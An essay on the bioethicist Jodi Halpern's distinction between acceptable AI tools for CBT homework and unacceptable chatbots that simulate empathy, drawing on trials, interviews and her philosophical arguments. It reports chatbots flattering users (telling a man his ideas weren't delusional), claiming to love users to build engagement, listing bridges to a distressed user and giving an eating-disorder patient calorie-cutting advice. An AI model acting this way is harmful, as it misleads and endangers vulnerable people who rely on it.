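# Jodi Halpern on acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI in mental health care

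## Who Jodi Halpern is and where she draws the line

Jodi Halpern is a psychiatrist and professor of bioethics at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied empathy in medicine for three decades. She accepts AI chatbots that lead people through the structured exercises of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), provided that strict ethical safeguards are in place and a human therapist stays involved. She opposes chatbots that act as emotional confidants or imitate a deep relationship with a therapist. She explained this position in a September 2025 interview with Windsor Johnston of NPR, the American public radio network. Michigan Public carried NPR's report as *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* (2025).

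As a small example of a good use, Halpern said a chatbot could help someone with social anxiety practise talking to a barista and then build up to harder conversations. Her example of a bad use was a bot that tells its user "I care about you", or even "I love you". She said such phrases create a false sense of intimacy, and people can form powerful attachments to these bots, which are "products, not professionals" and have neither the ethical training nor the oversight to handle those attachments.

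Halpern wants chatbots regulated, not banned outright. She has advised the California Senate on regulating them and supported SB 243, a state bill on companion chatbots. She sees the most urgent need for limits when users are children, teenagers, people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, or older adults with cognitive difficulties. In her account, a practice tool might help people with anxiety, while the wrong sort of bot might harm them. She judges a bot by what it does with the person rather than by the person's diagnosis.

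### From detached concern to empathic curiosity

Halpern studied doctors before she turned to AI. She holds an MD and a PhD in philosophy and did her psychiatry residency at UCLA, according to Thermal Speakers' *Jodi Halpern, MD, PhD*. At Berkeley she co-founded the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which trains early-career researchers in AI, gene editing and neuroscience to think about society. Her view of chatbots follows fairly directly from her first book, *From Detached Concern to Empathy: Humanizing Medical Practice* (2001).

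Detached concern was the older medical ideal. Charter for Compassion's *a social neuroscience perspective* explains that teachers of medicine traditionally told physicians to keep an emotional distance from patients, so that they would stay objective and limit their own negative emotions. A detached doctor may still be kind and understand that a patient is frightened, but treats feeling as something that interferes with judgement.

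Halpern and those who write about her work call her alternative clinical empathy, engaged curiosity and, more recently, empathic curiosity. *Empathy in patient care* quotes her definition of engaged curiosity as a "genuine, emotionally engaged interest in learning more" about the patient's emotional point of view and the clinician's own emotional response to it. Suppose a patient refuses an operation that would probably save his leg. A detached doctor notes that he is anxious and repeats the odds. A doctor working in Halpern's way notices her own irritation, takes it as a sign that she has missed something, and asks what he imagines the operation will be like. She might learn that his brother died on an operating table. She couldn't have deduced that from his anxiety, and she doesn't need to feel his fear to find it out.

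The definition also doesn't fit a common division in the literature between cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and emotional empathy (sharing the feeling). *Empathy in patient care* follows Halpern here, and builds its own notion of "empathic concern" on her engaged curiosity. Charter for Compassion points to research in which emotional connection did not necessarily lead to emotional turmoil. This weakens one argument for detachment, that involved doctors burn out, but it doesn't by itself show that curious doctors get better results.

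In August 2024 Halpern explained the idea to John Moe, host of the mental health podcast Depresh Mode. She described empathy as an effort to understand people unlike oneself, starting from the view that "everyone is a world you don't already know". She said it is more than having someone say the right words to you, and at its best it goes both ways. Anyone who accepts this account has reason to doubt a chatbot's empathy, however well its replies are phrased. Someone who thinks empathy means making another person feel understood will be much less troubled.

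### The two kinds of therapy behind the line

Halpern told Moe that she was being "very reductive" in sorting psychotherapy into a couple of types, but her argument relies heavily on this simplification.

CBT is structured, goal-directed therapy in which patients practise noticing and changing their thoughts and facing what they fear. Halpern regards it as more behavioural than cognitive because so much of it is exposure, in which the patient meets the feared thought or situation in small doses until it no longer frightens them. For example, a man might avoid cafés because he expects to stammer and be laughed at. In the session, he and the therapist write down this prediction, and he rates how firmly he believes it. They agree that he will order a coffee and ask the barista one question. He does this three times during the week and brings back notes on what happened. If nobody laughed, the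 next task is a little harder.

As in that example, patients typically do most of the work outside the therapist's office. When Halpern was training as a psychiatrist some thirty years ago, she didn't require patients to come every week, partly because of the expense. They did much of the therapy as homework, with a journal. Software that takes over this homework replaces a paper exercise and can leave the therapist's role unchanged.

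Psychodynamic therapy works through the emotional relationship between patient and therapist. For example, a woman might arrive cold and give one-word answers after her therapist has been away for two weeks. He asks what the break was like for her rather than setting an exercise. She says it made no difference, then that he must have been glad of the rest, and eventually she talks about her father, who used to leave for months at a time. She has been treating the therapist as though he were her father. Psychotherapists call this transference, in which a patient carries feelings from important earlier relationships over to the therapist. The feelings may be love or longing as well as anger, and the therapist has to bear them without exploiting them and help the patient see where they come from.

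Transference makes a patient in psychodynamic therapy dependent on the therapist for a time, which is tolerable because the therapist has training and answers to a profession. Halpern objects to bots that imitate this kind of therapy because they can set off the same feelings with nobody there to deal with them. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a scoping review of 101 articles, cites a similar argument by Fiske and colleagues that patients would be vulnerable with conversational AI because it cannot deal with their transference.

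The boundary between the two therapies is less clear than Halpern's use of it suggests, because CBT also involves a relationship. Researchers call this the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. They usually measure it by questionnaire, and companies have given the questionnaire to chatbot users. Halpern mentioned to Moe a small, two-week company study in which patients came to trust a bot and formed an alliance with it. She responded that nobody had followed such patients for more than a few weeks, though she allowed that longer studies might have appeared since. Her response is reasonable, but if people bond with a program that only sets exercises, then limiting a bot to CBT won't by itself prevent attachment.

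### Chatbots and the companies behind them

A scripted chatbot selects its replies from ones that people wrote in advance. A generative chatbot generates new replies with a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. A clinician can therefore read everything a scripted chatbot might tell patients before any of them use it, but no one can do this for a generative chatbot.

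Halpern likes to cite ELIZA, a forerunner of today's chatbots written at MIT in the 1960s. It did little more than repeat people's own words back to them, but they found it helpful. She takes this as evidence that feeling better after talking to a machine is real and unsurprising, and that it reveals little about whether the machine understood anything.

A companion chatbot takes the role of a friend, partner or confidant and keeps up the relationship over time. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 243* (2025), described how chatbots developed from simple customer-service tools into language-model products that companies market as able to form emotional relationships. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 1119* (2026), defined companion chatbots as generative AI tools that "simulate human connection".

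When Moe asked where AI was in use in mental health, Halpern said she was no statistician and described three settings. Hospital systems were turning to AI for medical records and administrative work, which she welcomed. For-profit firms that call themselves mental health or behavioural health companies were developing bots to treat people. These firms go through at least some channels at the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, so somebody can inspect them. The third setting, which she thought was probably bigger still, was companion companies, which sell relationships and don't describe themselves as health companies. She had heard figures as high as 100 million for their use, apparently counting accounts, but said no one had been able to tell her how many people that meant.

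Halpern complained that companion chatbot companies advertise to Facebook groups for people with serious depression and anxiety while avoiding the label that would bring them under patient-protection rules. She declined to name any company, which makes the claim hard to check. She also called these companies unregulated, which was more accurate in August 2024 than it is now, because California has bills that specifically address companion chatbots.

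This division is by type of provider, but the line she drew for NPR is based on behaviour, so the two don't always classify an app the same way. Wysa, an app with 5 million users, presents itself as a mental health tool. The Week's *Your therapist, the chatbot* reported that the app, whose mascot is a cartoon penguin, promises a friend "that's empathetic, helpful, and will never judge". Wysa's label places it with the mental health companies, but that promise is the kind of language Halpern objects to.

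ChatGPT is harder to classify because OpenAI built it for general use and it fits none of the three settings. Johnston's NPR report described two people who rely on it. Kristen Johansson, 32, lost her therapist of five years when the therapist stopped taking insurance and the price of a session rose from $30 to $275. She now talks to ChatGPT daily and says that "she is right there to comfort me" after a bad dream. Kevin Lynch, a 71-year-old retired project manager, gives it examples of conversations with his wife that went badly and asks what he could have said differently. Lynch's use looks much like the barista exercise, though no therapist coordinates it, and Johansson's looks like the confidant that Halpern warns against. Because both use the same product, Halpern's line is easier to apply to uses than to products, which is a difficulty for anyone writing rules for companies.

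### Her main statements since 2021

Halpern's book *Engineering Empathy* is supposed to set out her views on AI and therapeutic relationships at length, but there is no sign that it has come out. Berlin Science Week's *Jodi Halpern* (2023) listed it as a research project, Halpern told Moe in 2024 that she was writing it, and Mesa Refuge's *Jodi Halpern* calls it a planned book. For now, readers have to piece her position together from short papers and interviews, and some of the key wording in the interviews is the reporter's. For instance, the conditions on CBT tools in the NPR report are Johnston's paraphrase.

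The main statements are these. None from 2026 has come to light, though a fuller search might find one.

- 26 May 2021, paper in the journal *AI & Society*, with the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather: AI cannot replace human empathy in health care, as San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021) announced.
- 8 February 2024, radio interview, Conversations on Health Care's *Mental Health's AI Revolution* (2024): the ethical problems in how companies market mental health bots.
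- May 2024, two-page letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with nine co-authors: Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, took up the question in their title.
- 26 August 2024, podcast interview on Depresh Mode, an episode that Metacast lists as *The Muddy Ethical Ground of AI Mental Healthcare with Dr. Jodi Halpern* (2024): the three settings, and empathic curiosity.
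- September 2025, interview for NPR: the line between CBT tools and emotional confidants.
- 2 November 2025, comments to ABC News in Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025): letting a child talk to chatbots is like letting the child get into a stranger's car.
- 14 November 2025, interview for KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*: teenagers who abruptly lose a companion chatbot may be at risk.

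## Uses she accepts: paperwork, journaling and structured practice

Halpern is most comfortable with AI that never speaks to a patient. Her first example on Depresh Mode was medical record-keeping. She said that about 70% of primary care visits involve some mental health need, which usually goes unmet, and that burnt-out doctors are poor at noticing it. Doctors look at the screen instead of the patient during the visit and, by her figures, spend another two and a half hours after dinner catching up on records. If software wrote the notes, they might have the attention to notice, for example, that a woman who came in about headaches hasn't slept since her divorce.

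This use is already common. According to the Steinberg Institute's *AI and mental health*, AI tools transcribe sessions, draft notes and intake summaries, and help with billing. Tools that write up therapy sessions raise a privacy question that Halpern didn't discuss with Moe. Her argument also assumes that the time saved goes to patients. She told him that health systems try to squeeze every dollar out of patient care, and a hospital run that way could use the time to book more appointments instead.

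Halpern said AI can "definitely" help with diagnosis but didn't go into detail. Two informal tests suggest why a clinician should stay involved. In CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?*, the doctor and reporter Jon LaPook posed as a depressed father and told Woebot, a scripted CBT chatbot, that he couldn't do anything about his problem and would "jump that bridge" when he came to it. Woebot offered him helplines, but it didn't when he used the bridge phrase alone. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist, described a worse failure on WNYC's *The Future of Using AI for Therapy*. In April 2025, someone told ChatGPT that they had lost their job and asked for tall bridges in New York, and ChatGPT listed some. Newer models may well catch both warnings, but a missed warning does less harm when a doctor is also asking questions.

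Halpern also expects AI to speed up mental illness research by analysing data faster. This is probably her least controversial example, since no patient has to rely on the software directly.

### The smart journal

Moe suggested to Halpern that talking to a chatbot, with only one person involved, is a form of journaling. She answered that she had been arguing this for over seven years. She would like companies to present their mental health bots as smart journals, or interactive notebooks for self-reflection. She says that journaling has proven benefits and that people who know they are using a notebook can see the result as "empathy for yourself". She would even allow such a tool in schools, as a supplement between a child's sessions with a human therapist.

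If a teenager writes that lunch was awful again, a paper diary only stores the sentence, but a smart journal might also prompt her to describe what happened just before she started to feel bad. On Friday, it might show her that four of the week's five worst entries mention the same table. It can do this without offering sympathy. She can take the page to her counsellor, who will then have something specific to ask about.

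Calling a chatbot a journal only helps if it behaves like one. Unlike a paper notebook, a chatbot can agree with its user, and Moore told WNYC that chatbots are "incredibly sycophantic". He mentioned a man who kept asking ChatGPT whether his ideas were delusional, and it kept telling him they weren't. Relabelling ChatGPT as a journal would not make him safer. Halpern's proposal therefore has to cover how the tool replies as well as how it is advertised.

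### Why CBT is the dividing case

Halpern would let software lead a patient through part of the treatment only in CBT, because of its homework. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, describe homework as a key predictor of how well CBT patients do and whether they stay in treatment, since it carries new skills into everyday life. The exercises also have a set form, so a clinician can say beforehand what a correct version looks like, whereas psychodynamic therapy has no comparable part that software could lead.

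Halpern's barista example names only a first step and a direction. Filled in for one patient, it might go like this:

| Step | What the chatbot does | What the therapist does |
|---|---|---|
| Order a coffee and ask the barista a question | Plays the barista, then asks the patient to write down what he expects to go wrong | Picks the step with him and limits the rehearsals, so that he actually goes to the café |
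| Chat with a colleague for two minutes | Plays a colleague who seems distracted, and logs how the real chat went | Reads the log and asks about the two days he skipped |
| Disagree with a friend | Lets him try different wordings on a friend who gets annoyed | Asks where he learned that disagreement ends friendships |
| Tell his manager that he has too much work | Helps him plan an opening sentence | Decides with him whether he is ready, and deals with the aftermath if it goes badly |

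In *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with five therapists to design a tool of this kind. It is a chatbot for imaginal exposure, in which a patient vividly imagines a feared situation until it becomes less frightening. The user picks one of eight situations, such as a party or a job interview. The chatbot asks about the place, the sights and sounds, the other people and the user's feelings, usually over 10 to 15 exchanges. It then writes a script ("You step into the crowded room...") and turns it into a recording that the user can replay.

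Nineteen young adults completed 88 of these exercises in two weeks. One said the tool had helped them avoid catastrophising about a new roommate. Another complained that it "just regurgitated what I said to it". The therapists liked how vivid the scripts were, but one said the chatbot didn't explore the history behind a fear, and it didn't build on what users had told it before. A therapist would have to do both. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool reduced anyone's anxiety.

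*VChatter* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent acts as the psychotherapist and designs the exposure plan, while two others play the people the user has to talk to, at low, medium and high difficulty. Ten people tried it for six days, with encouraging reports. The exercises are very close to Halpern's example, but software also does the tasks in the right-hand column of the table, so the system on its own would not meet her requirement of a human therapist.

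Such practice can go wrong if the chatbot is too pleasant, since real baristas can be rude. This seems avoidable. Kevin Lynch, the retired project manager who uses ChatGPT to rehearse conversations with his wife, told NPR that it sometimes answered with frustration, as she might, and softened when he changed his tone.

Reassurance is a harder problem. Therapists call something a safety behaviour if it gets a patient through a feared situation but prevents him from learning that he would have been fine without it. A chatbot on his phone could easily become one. Michael Heinz, a Dartmouth psychiatrist, hopes instead for a chatbot that accompanies patients during exposures and guides them through the exercises (VTDigger, *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*, 2026).

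*Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Exposure Therapy*, a case report about a woman with a fear of vomiting and panic disorder, shows how small the difference is. From her 24th session, she talked to ChatGPT during frightening exposures. To keep the tool from becoming a safety behaviour, her treatment included a 15-minute briefing on its limits, and the conversations were seven-minute rounds of general knowledge questions. She reported that her anxiety dropped within seconds. But safety behaviours also bring quick relief, and a single case isn't enough to tell whether the conversations had become one.

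### What coordination would involve

According to Michigan Public's version of the NPR report, Halpern's conditions for CBT tools include strict safeguards, an evidence-based method and "coordination with a real therapist". She also wants patients to tell their therapist about the bot. Many don't, she said, because they are afraid of being judged. The therapist then can't help them understand what is going on emotionally, and conflicting guidance can undermine the therapy. For example, a therapist might be teaching a man to tolerate not knowing whether he offended someone, while every night a chatbot assures him that he didn't.

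The report doesn't define coordination, which could involve very different amounts of work. At a minimum, the patient tells the therapist about the bot. Windsor Johnston, the NPR reporter, did this. She had been talking to a chatbot she named Alice about her husband's death, and when she finally showed it to her therapist, the therapist was glad she had it between sessions. Disclosure can't be enough for Halpern, because Alice was still a comforter and companion after Johnston disclosed it. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* recommends that clinicians routinely ask about AI use at intake. That seems better, because it doesn't depend on an embarrassed patient speaking up.

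Fuller coordination would work like the old worksheet, with the therapist choosing the exercise, setting limits on what the chatbot may do, and reading a short record before the next session. This comes closest to what Halpern describes, and it would add little work to a therapist's week. But it wouldn't catch a dangerous exchange on the night it happened unless someone also monitored the conversations as they took place.

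### What the trials found

Woebot was an early test of a chatbot restricted to CBT. CBS News reported that its writers drafted questions and answers and revised them in weekly video meetings, and programmers then coded them. In the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, college students used Woebot for two weeks while a comparison group received only information. Depression fell further in the Woebot group, by about 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Anxiety didn't differ between the groups. The company shut the app down in mid-2025.

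A chatbot's script no longer protects patients once the chatbot can depart from it. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped develop Tessa, a closed chatbot for preventing eating disorders. After a technology company took over the programming, Tessa suggested that a woman with a history of eating disorders cut calories and measure her body fat with a caliper. Fitzsimmons-Craft's best guess was that the company had added generative features. Anyone relying on strict guardrails would need to know when the vendor changes the software.

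Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson developed Therabot at Dartmouth. It is a generative chatbot trained on expert-written dialogues based on CBT. In *randomized trial of a generative ai chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for four more.

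Users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). These figures compare users with their own earlier scores, so some of the drop may have come with time alone. In all three groups, users also did significantly better than people on the waiting list, which is a more informative comparison. But as Moore pointed out, a waiting list is basically no treatment, so the trial can't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist or even a good workbook.

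The trial also did not test the arrangement Halpern recommends. Almost three-quarters of the users were receiving no other treatment, so most used Therabot in place of a therapist, under the supervision of research staff. The staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times, for instance when it gave medical advice. Users sent about 260 messages each, so either kind of intervention occurred roughly once per thousand messages. Moore said that a clinician screened every message. A therapist doing the same for 30 patients would have to read about 7,800 patient messages, plus the chatbot's replies.

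Trials in clinical settings might test something closer to her proposal. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several such trials are finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to bring Therabot to market, which gives them a financial interest in the results.

The most useful evidence on whether the benefit comes from the exercise itself is a trial by McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work for Limbic, the company whose generative CBT app they tested. They randomly assigned 540 adults with raised anxiety or depression to the app or to a digital workbook with the same CBT course. Over six weeks the app group opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but their symptoms improved no more than the workbook group's. This fits Halpern's view that such software is a modern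 form of pen-and-paper homework. It also weakens the case for using a chatbot at all, at least for people who would fill in the workbook. None of the participants was in therapy, and without an untreated group the trial can't show how much either version helped.

Her own example, the barista exercise, has less support than CBT chatbots in general. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. For anxiety, the difference across eight trials was 0.03, effectively zero. Only one of the ten trials included exposure, the technique the barista exercise uses, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the poor result for anxiety. They also note that a chatbot gets little information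 from a patient's face or posture, so it may push too hard or at the wrong moment.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 18 studies of adolescents and young adults and found that anxiety was 0.37 standard deviations lower among chatbot users. The review wasn't limited to CBT, and results varied widely between studies. The barista exercise is a sensible extension of a proven therapy, but there is hardly any trial evidence on it so far.

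There is a little evidence that structure itself helps. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 45 students either a chatbot built around dialectical behaviour therapy (a structured training in handling emotions), a general-purpose chatbot or a web page. Adherence was 71% with the structured chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot. With so few students, these differences are only suggestive.

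### Does the line hold inside CBT?

Therabot's users rated their therapeutic alliance with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. This seems to support Halpern's openness to CBT tools, since a good alliance tends to go with good results. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, studied 299 adults using a generative chatbot and also found that those who formed an early alliance did better. That study had no control group, and people who were already improving may have thought more highly of the chatbot as a result.

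But the alliance score measures more than the bond, so a user could score fairly high because the exercises made sense to him, which wouldn't trouble Halpern. Still, Jacobson saw that users often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night, and he hadn't expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". The trial ran longer than the two-week company study Halpern mentioned to Moe and, like that study, suggests that basing the software on CBT doesn't prevent users from becoming attached to it.

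The opposite objection is that CBT needs the human relationship too. The psychoanalyst Miguel Bellosta Batalla told El País that unforeseen moments occur in every session, even in CBT, and can matter a great deal to the patient if the therapist handles them well. Santodomingo's article, *La Inteligencia Artificial es mi psicólogo*, also quotes John Tench of Wysa, who explained that the bot steers users back to its clinical tools when they stray from their feelings and thoughts. Wysa's designers therefore deliberately left out the unforeseen moments that Bellosta Batalla values.

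This is a strong objection to a CBT chatbot that works alone, but a much weaker one to Halpern's version, in which the patient still has sessions where such moments can happen. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, cite a study of an older, therapist-guided internet program. Patients' relationship with the program predicted how far their symptoms fell, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they kept going. If that holds for chatbots, even occasional sessions with a therapist may be the reason a patient finishes the exercises.

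Actual products are harder to sort. When Santodomingo tried Wysa, it was dry and rather rigid. Pi, a conversational chatbot, was very affectionate and suggested that low self-esteem might come from an unhealthy relationship with one's mother. Those two are easy to classify, but Santodomingo found the boundary between the two types unclear in general, especially in companies' advertising. Limbic's app includes both types. Halpern could accept its CBT exercises, but not its "Let's Chat" feature, which offers empathetic conversation about whatever is on the user's mind.

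*As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a California bill that makes a distinction similar to Halpern's. The bill, by state senator Steve Padilla, would let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. A chatbot running exercises that a therapist had assigned might count as support, but without a therapist involved it might count as practising therapy. Coordination with a therapist, which Halpern requires, would then decide whether the use was legal.

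Rubin and colleagues ask how much a patient wants practical tools and how much he wants human connection. They treat these as separate scales, so one patient may want a lot of both. AI is better suited to providing tools than connection. But patients may misjudge what they need, and their needs can change during treatment. A man who asks for help talking to baristas may turn out to be lonely, and a program that only runs the exercise isn't designed to detect that.

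Moore's main concern is control. He is fairly relaxed about chatbots that do narrow jobs, such as rephrasing a distressing thought, but worries when one is "in the driver's seat", giving advice that the user can't check. He and Halpern would mostly approve of the same CBT tools, but they differ over companions. When asked about people who have romances with chatbots, Moore saw no particular problem as long as the romance didn't crowd out human relationships. He would probably worry less about a flirtatious chatbot than about a CBT chatbot that confidently gave bad advice.

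## Why she rejects machines that simulate empathy

Unlike Moore, Halpern objects as soon as a machine says it cares. She claims that such machines can't feel anything, that their expressions of care deceive people, and that those expressions do harm. These three claims are different but easy to confuse. A machine might comfort someone honestly even though it has no feelings, and a being with real feelings might still be a terrible therapist.

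### Empathy as a way of paying attention

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) that empathic AI is impossible, immoral or both. They limited this claim to the kinds of patient care that empathy improves, and said AI had enormous potential elsewhere in medicine, such as in diagnosis.

They define clinical empathy as "emotion-guided imagining" of what a particular moment feels like or means to a patient. Empathy takes more than recognising emotions, though they think AI may do that quite well. Psychopaths are also very good at recognising emotions and can use the skill to manipulate people. An empathic clinician also responds emotionally to the patient and wants to help.

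The paper gives medical reasons for wanting empathy from doctors. Studies found that patients drop hints, such as saying very anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and tell the rest only if the doctor seems to notice. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations as prescribed, and they are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor. They tend to trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients who sensed empathy while discussing their diagnosis also sought treatment and support groups more actively afterward.

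All these findings concern what patients perceived. They don't show that the doctors felt anything, and a good enough actor might have got the same results. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a machine that patients merely believe to be empathic, and the authors need further arguments to do so.

### Why they see an obstacle in principle

Their main argument is that empathy isn't a kind of inference. They borrow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that someone who says "My head aches" hasn't checked any evidence first. In the same way, they say, we don't usually empathise by studying a face, matching it to our own past expressions and working out what the person must feel. Instead, the other person's changes of mood move us, and this guides what we imagine. AI can only infer, by applying a general model of patients to the data about this one. More computing power would improve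 its inferences, but on this account it still wouldn't have empathy.

Halpern and her coauthors argue that even a close imitation of empathy, which they call "empathy*", is not good enough because it lacks the right kind of attention. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient has stopped asking when he can go home. She notices because she wants to help him. A machine has no such intention, so in their view, if it picks out the same detail, it is right only by accident.

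This is the weakest step in the argument. If a system picked out such details nine times in ten, its training would have made it reliable, and it would be odd to call its success an accident. The authors would have to show that the missing intention makes a difference to patients, and they don't test that.

The argument Halpern and her coauthors made in 2021 doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, though San Francisco State University's news summary gave AI's inability to experience emotion as the reason. They say that a person giving empathy needs no particular inner sensation, only attention that follows the other person's emotional shifts. In a footnote they add that even a conscious computer would fail, because it would lack the social and emotional motivation behind such attention. In 2024, however, Halpern told Depresh Mode that empathy requires sentience or consciousness, and that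 "you'd have to be able to feel emotions yourself". Good evidence of a conscious machine would therefore weaken what she said in the interview but not the 2021 argument.

### Why they think substitution is wrong

The moral argument applies even if the imitation works. People with mild to moderate dementia might feel less lonely because they believe a robot cares about them. The authors accept that robot pets have already reduced loneliness in such patients, but they regard comfort that depends on deception as a serious violation of respect for persons. They would rather arrange supervised visits from real animals or use AI to connect patients with other people.

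For competent patients who know they are using AI, the authors accept a tool that gives feedback on feelings, like Halpern's smart journal, but they object to calling it empathy. Health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer human hours, and the authors fear that if software is called empathic, people will come to expect less empathy from staff. That could hurt patients who never mistook the software for a person. This prediction is plausible, but the paper has no evidence that it has come true.

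*Why care resists coding* (2026) makes a similar argument, mainly against AI that replaces part of a carer's relationship with patients. It allows for AI that supports clinicians who remain answerable for what they tell patients. This position is close to Halpern's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable uses.

The two halves of the 2021 paper create a dilemma for anyone who wants to build an empathic chatbot. The benefits come from a patient's sense that somebody is worried about her. If she believes this of a machine, she is mistaken, and if she doesn't believe it, the benefits should disappear. The problem is worse for some uses than for others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, which only has to be helpful, with mental health therapy, where many researchers think the patient has to feel truly cared for.

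### The experience machine

In their 2024 letter, Shteynberg and colleagues, who include Halpern and both her 2021 co-authors, use a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. They are responding to a possible defense of chatbots, that nothing important is missing if a patient feels cared for.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone using it would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose a lifetime of these experiences in advance. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought we want to do things and have real friends, as well as to feel as though we do. If he was right, we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

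A chatbot that seems to care can make a user feel understood even though nobody is there to understand her. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine has a reason to think that something is missing here too, even if the user feels as good as she would after talking to a friend.

The comparison is imperfect because Nozick's machine takes over a whole life and hides the truth, whereas a chatbot user can know what she is talking to and close the app after ten minutes. People may also refuse the machine because they don't want to abandon the life they already have. Nozick's subjects have a real life to go back to, but Kristen Johansson turned to ChatGPT after she could no longer afford her therapist. The thought experiment is a good reason to prefer a person when one is available, but a much weaker reason for Johansson to give up ChatGPT, and it doesn't show that using it harms her.

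### The clinical argument

In interviews, Halpern argues more as a psychotherapist. Minh Phuong (2025), in *Controversy grows over AI use in psychological counseling and therapy*, quotes her as "very concerned" about a bot replacing a human in therapy based on a "vulnerable emotional relationship". Patients are vulnerable because of transference, in which they carry old feelings over onto the therapist, and the dependence that goes with it.

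The danger in what Halpern calls a false sense of intimacy is that a person may become attached to a chatbot with nobody to help him understand the attachment. Suppose a man whose mother never had time for him begins, after some months of psychodynamic therapy, to resent his therapist for ending each session on the hour. She keeps doing so, tolerates his resentment and helps him see that he is really angry with his mother. If he confides in a companion chatbot instead, no session has to end, and the chatbot tells him that it cares and will always be there. He may become just as attached to it as he would to a therapist.

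No one with a therapist's duties is responsible for the chatbot either. Halpern told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, doesn't bind chatbot companies. In *Artificial Companions and Artificial Empathy*, the outline of a research project for September 2026, she writes that people can take a kind of responsibility for each other that AI can't. She plans to ask how being mortal, and able to suffer and grieve, shapes what people owe one another.

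Friends whom people confide in aren't licensed either, but they rarely encourage the one-sided dependence that a therapist has to manage, because they get tired, disagree and have troubles of their own. They also don't usually earn money from that dependence. Halpern told NPR that companies often design bots to maximise engagement, with more reassurance, validation and even flirtation.

This helps to explain her harshest charge, which is manipulation. She told El País that creating emotional intimacy by having a machine simulate empathy or compassion is manipulating people, as Santodomingo reported. This can be true even if the chatbot has no aims of its own, because the company has aims and decides whether its product says "I love you". Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* also treats the deception as a design choice, and warns that attached users may put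 too much trust in what a chatbot tells them. The charge is strongest against a company that profits from attachment, and is hard to apply to a hospital's CBT program that says "that sounds difficult" before the next exercise.

Still, companies can make false claims about CBT products. According to Santodomingo, Woebot's makers advertised it as empathic until Halpern and others criticised this in newspapers such as *The Washington Post*. Halpern would call it false advertising when companion companies claim that their bots care about users or love them, and she objects to such claims whatever kind of therapy the software offers.

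### What her line depends on

Halpern can object to a chatbot saying "I love you" without proving that AI could never feel. Her objection requires only that nobody has good grounds for believing that today's chatbots feel love. Rubin and colleagues make this more limited point when they call an AI's claim to share someone's experience "untruthful". Halpern's clinical argument would still apply if a future chatbot did have feelings, because a therapist who really does fall in love with a patient can do him a great deal of damage.

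The claim about deception supports rules on what chatbots say and how companies advertise them, but it can't justify opposing a companion that openly says it has no feelings. For that, Halpern needs the claim about harm, which is that people who form attachments to AI companions tend to end up worse off, or that they and others come to expect less of human care. Studies could prove this claim wrong.

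A user who knows she is talking to a bot may still be deceived, depending on what else she believes. Johansson pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and knows that it is an app. Someone in her position could still believe, wrongly, that the app is fond of her. Or she could be sure that it feels nothing and take comfort from it anyway, much as people cry at films they know to be fiction. She would then have no false belief, and it's hard to say that anyone has deceived her.

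Montemayor and colleagues would still call simulated empathy misleading, because it sets off responses in the brain that should be reserved for a living being in tune with us. By that reasoning a sad film would be misleading too, since it can set off the same responses. Unlike a film, though, a conversation with a machine has no set ending, and the machine can reply to the user and say that it missed her. "False intimacy" therefore describes the problem better than "deception."

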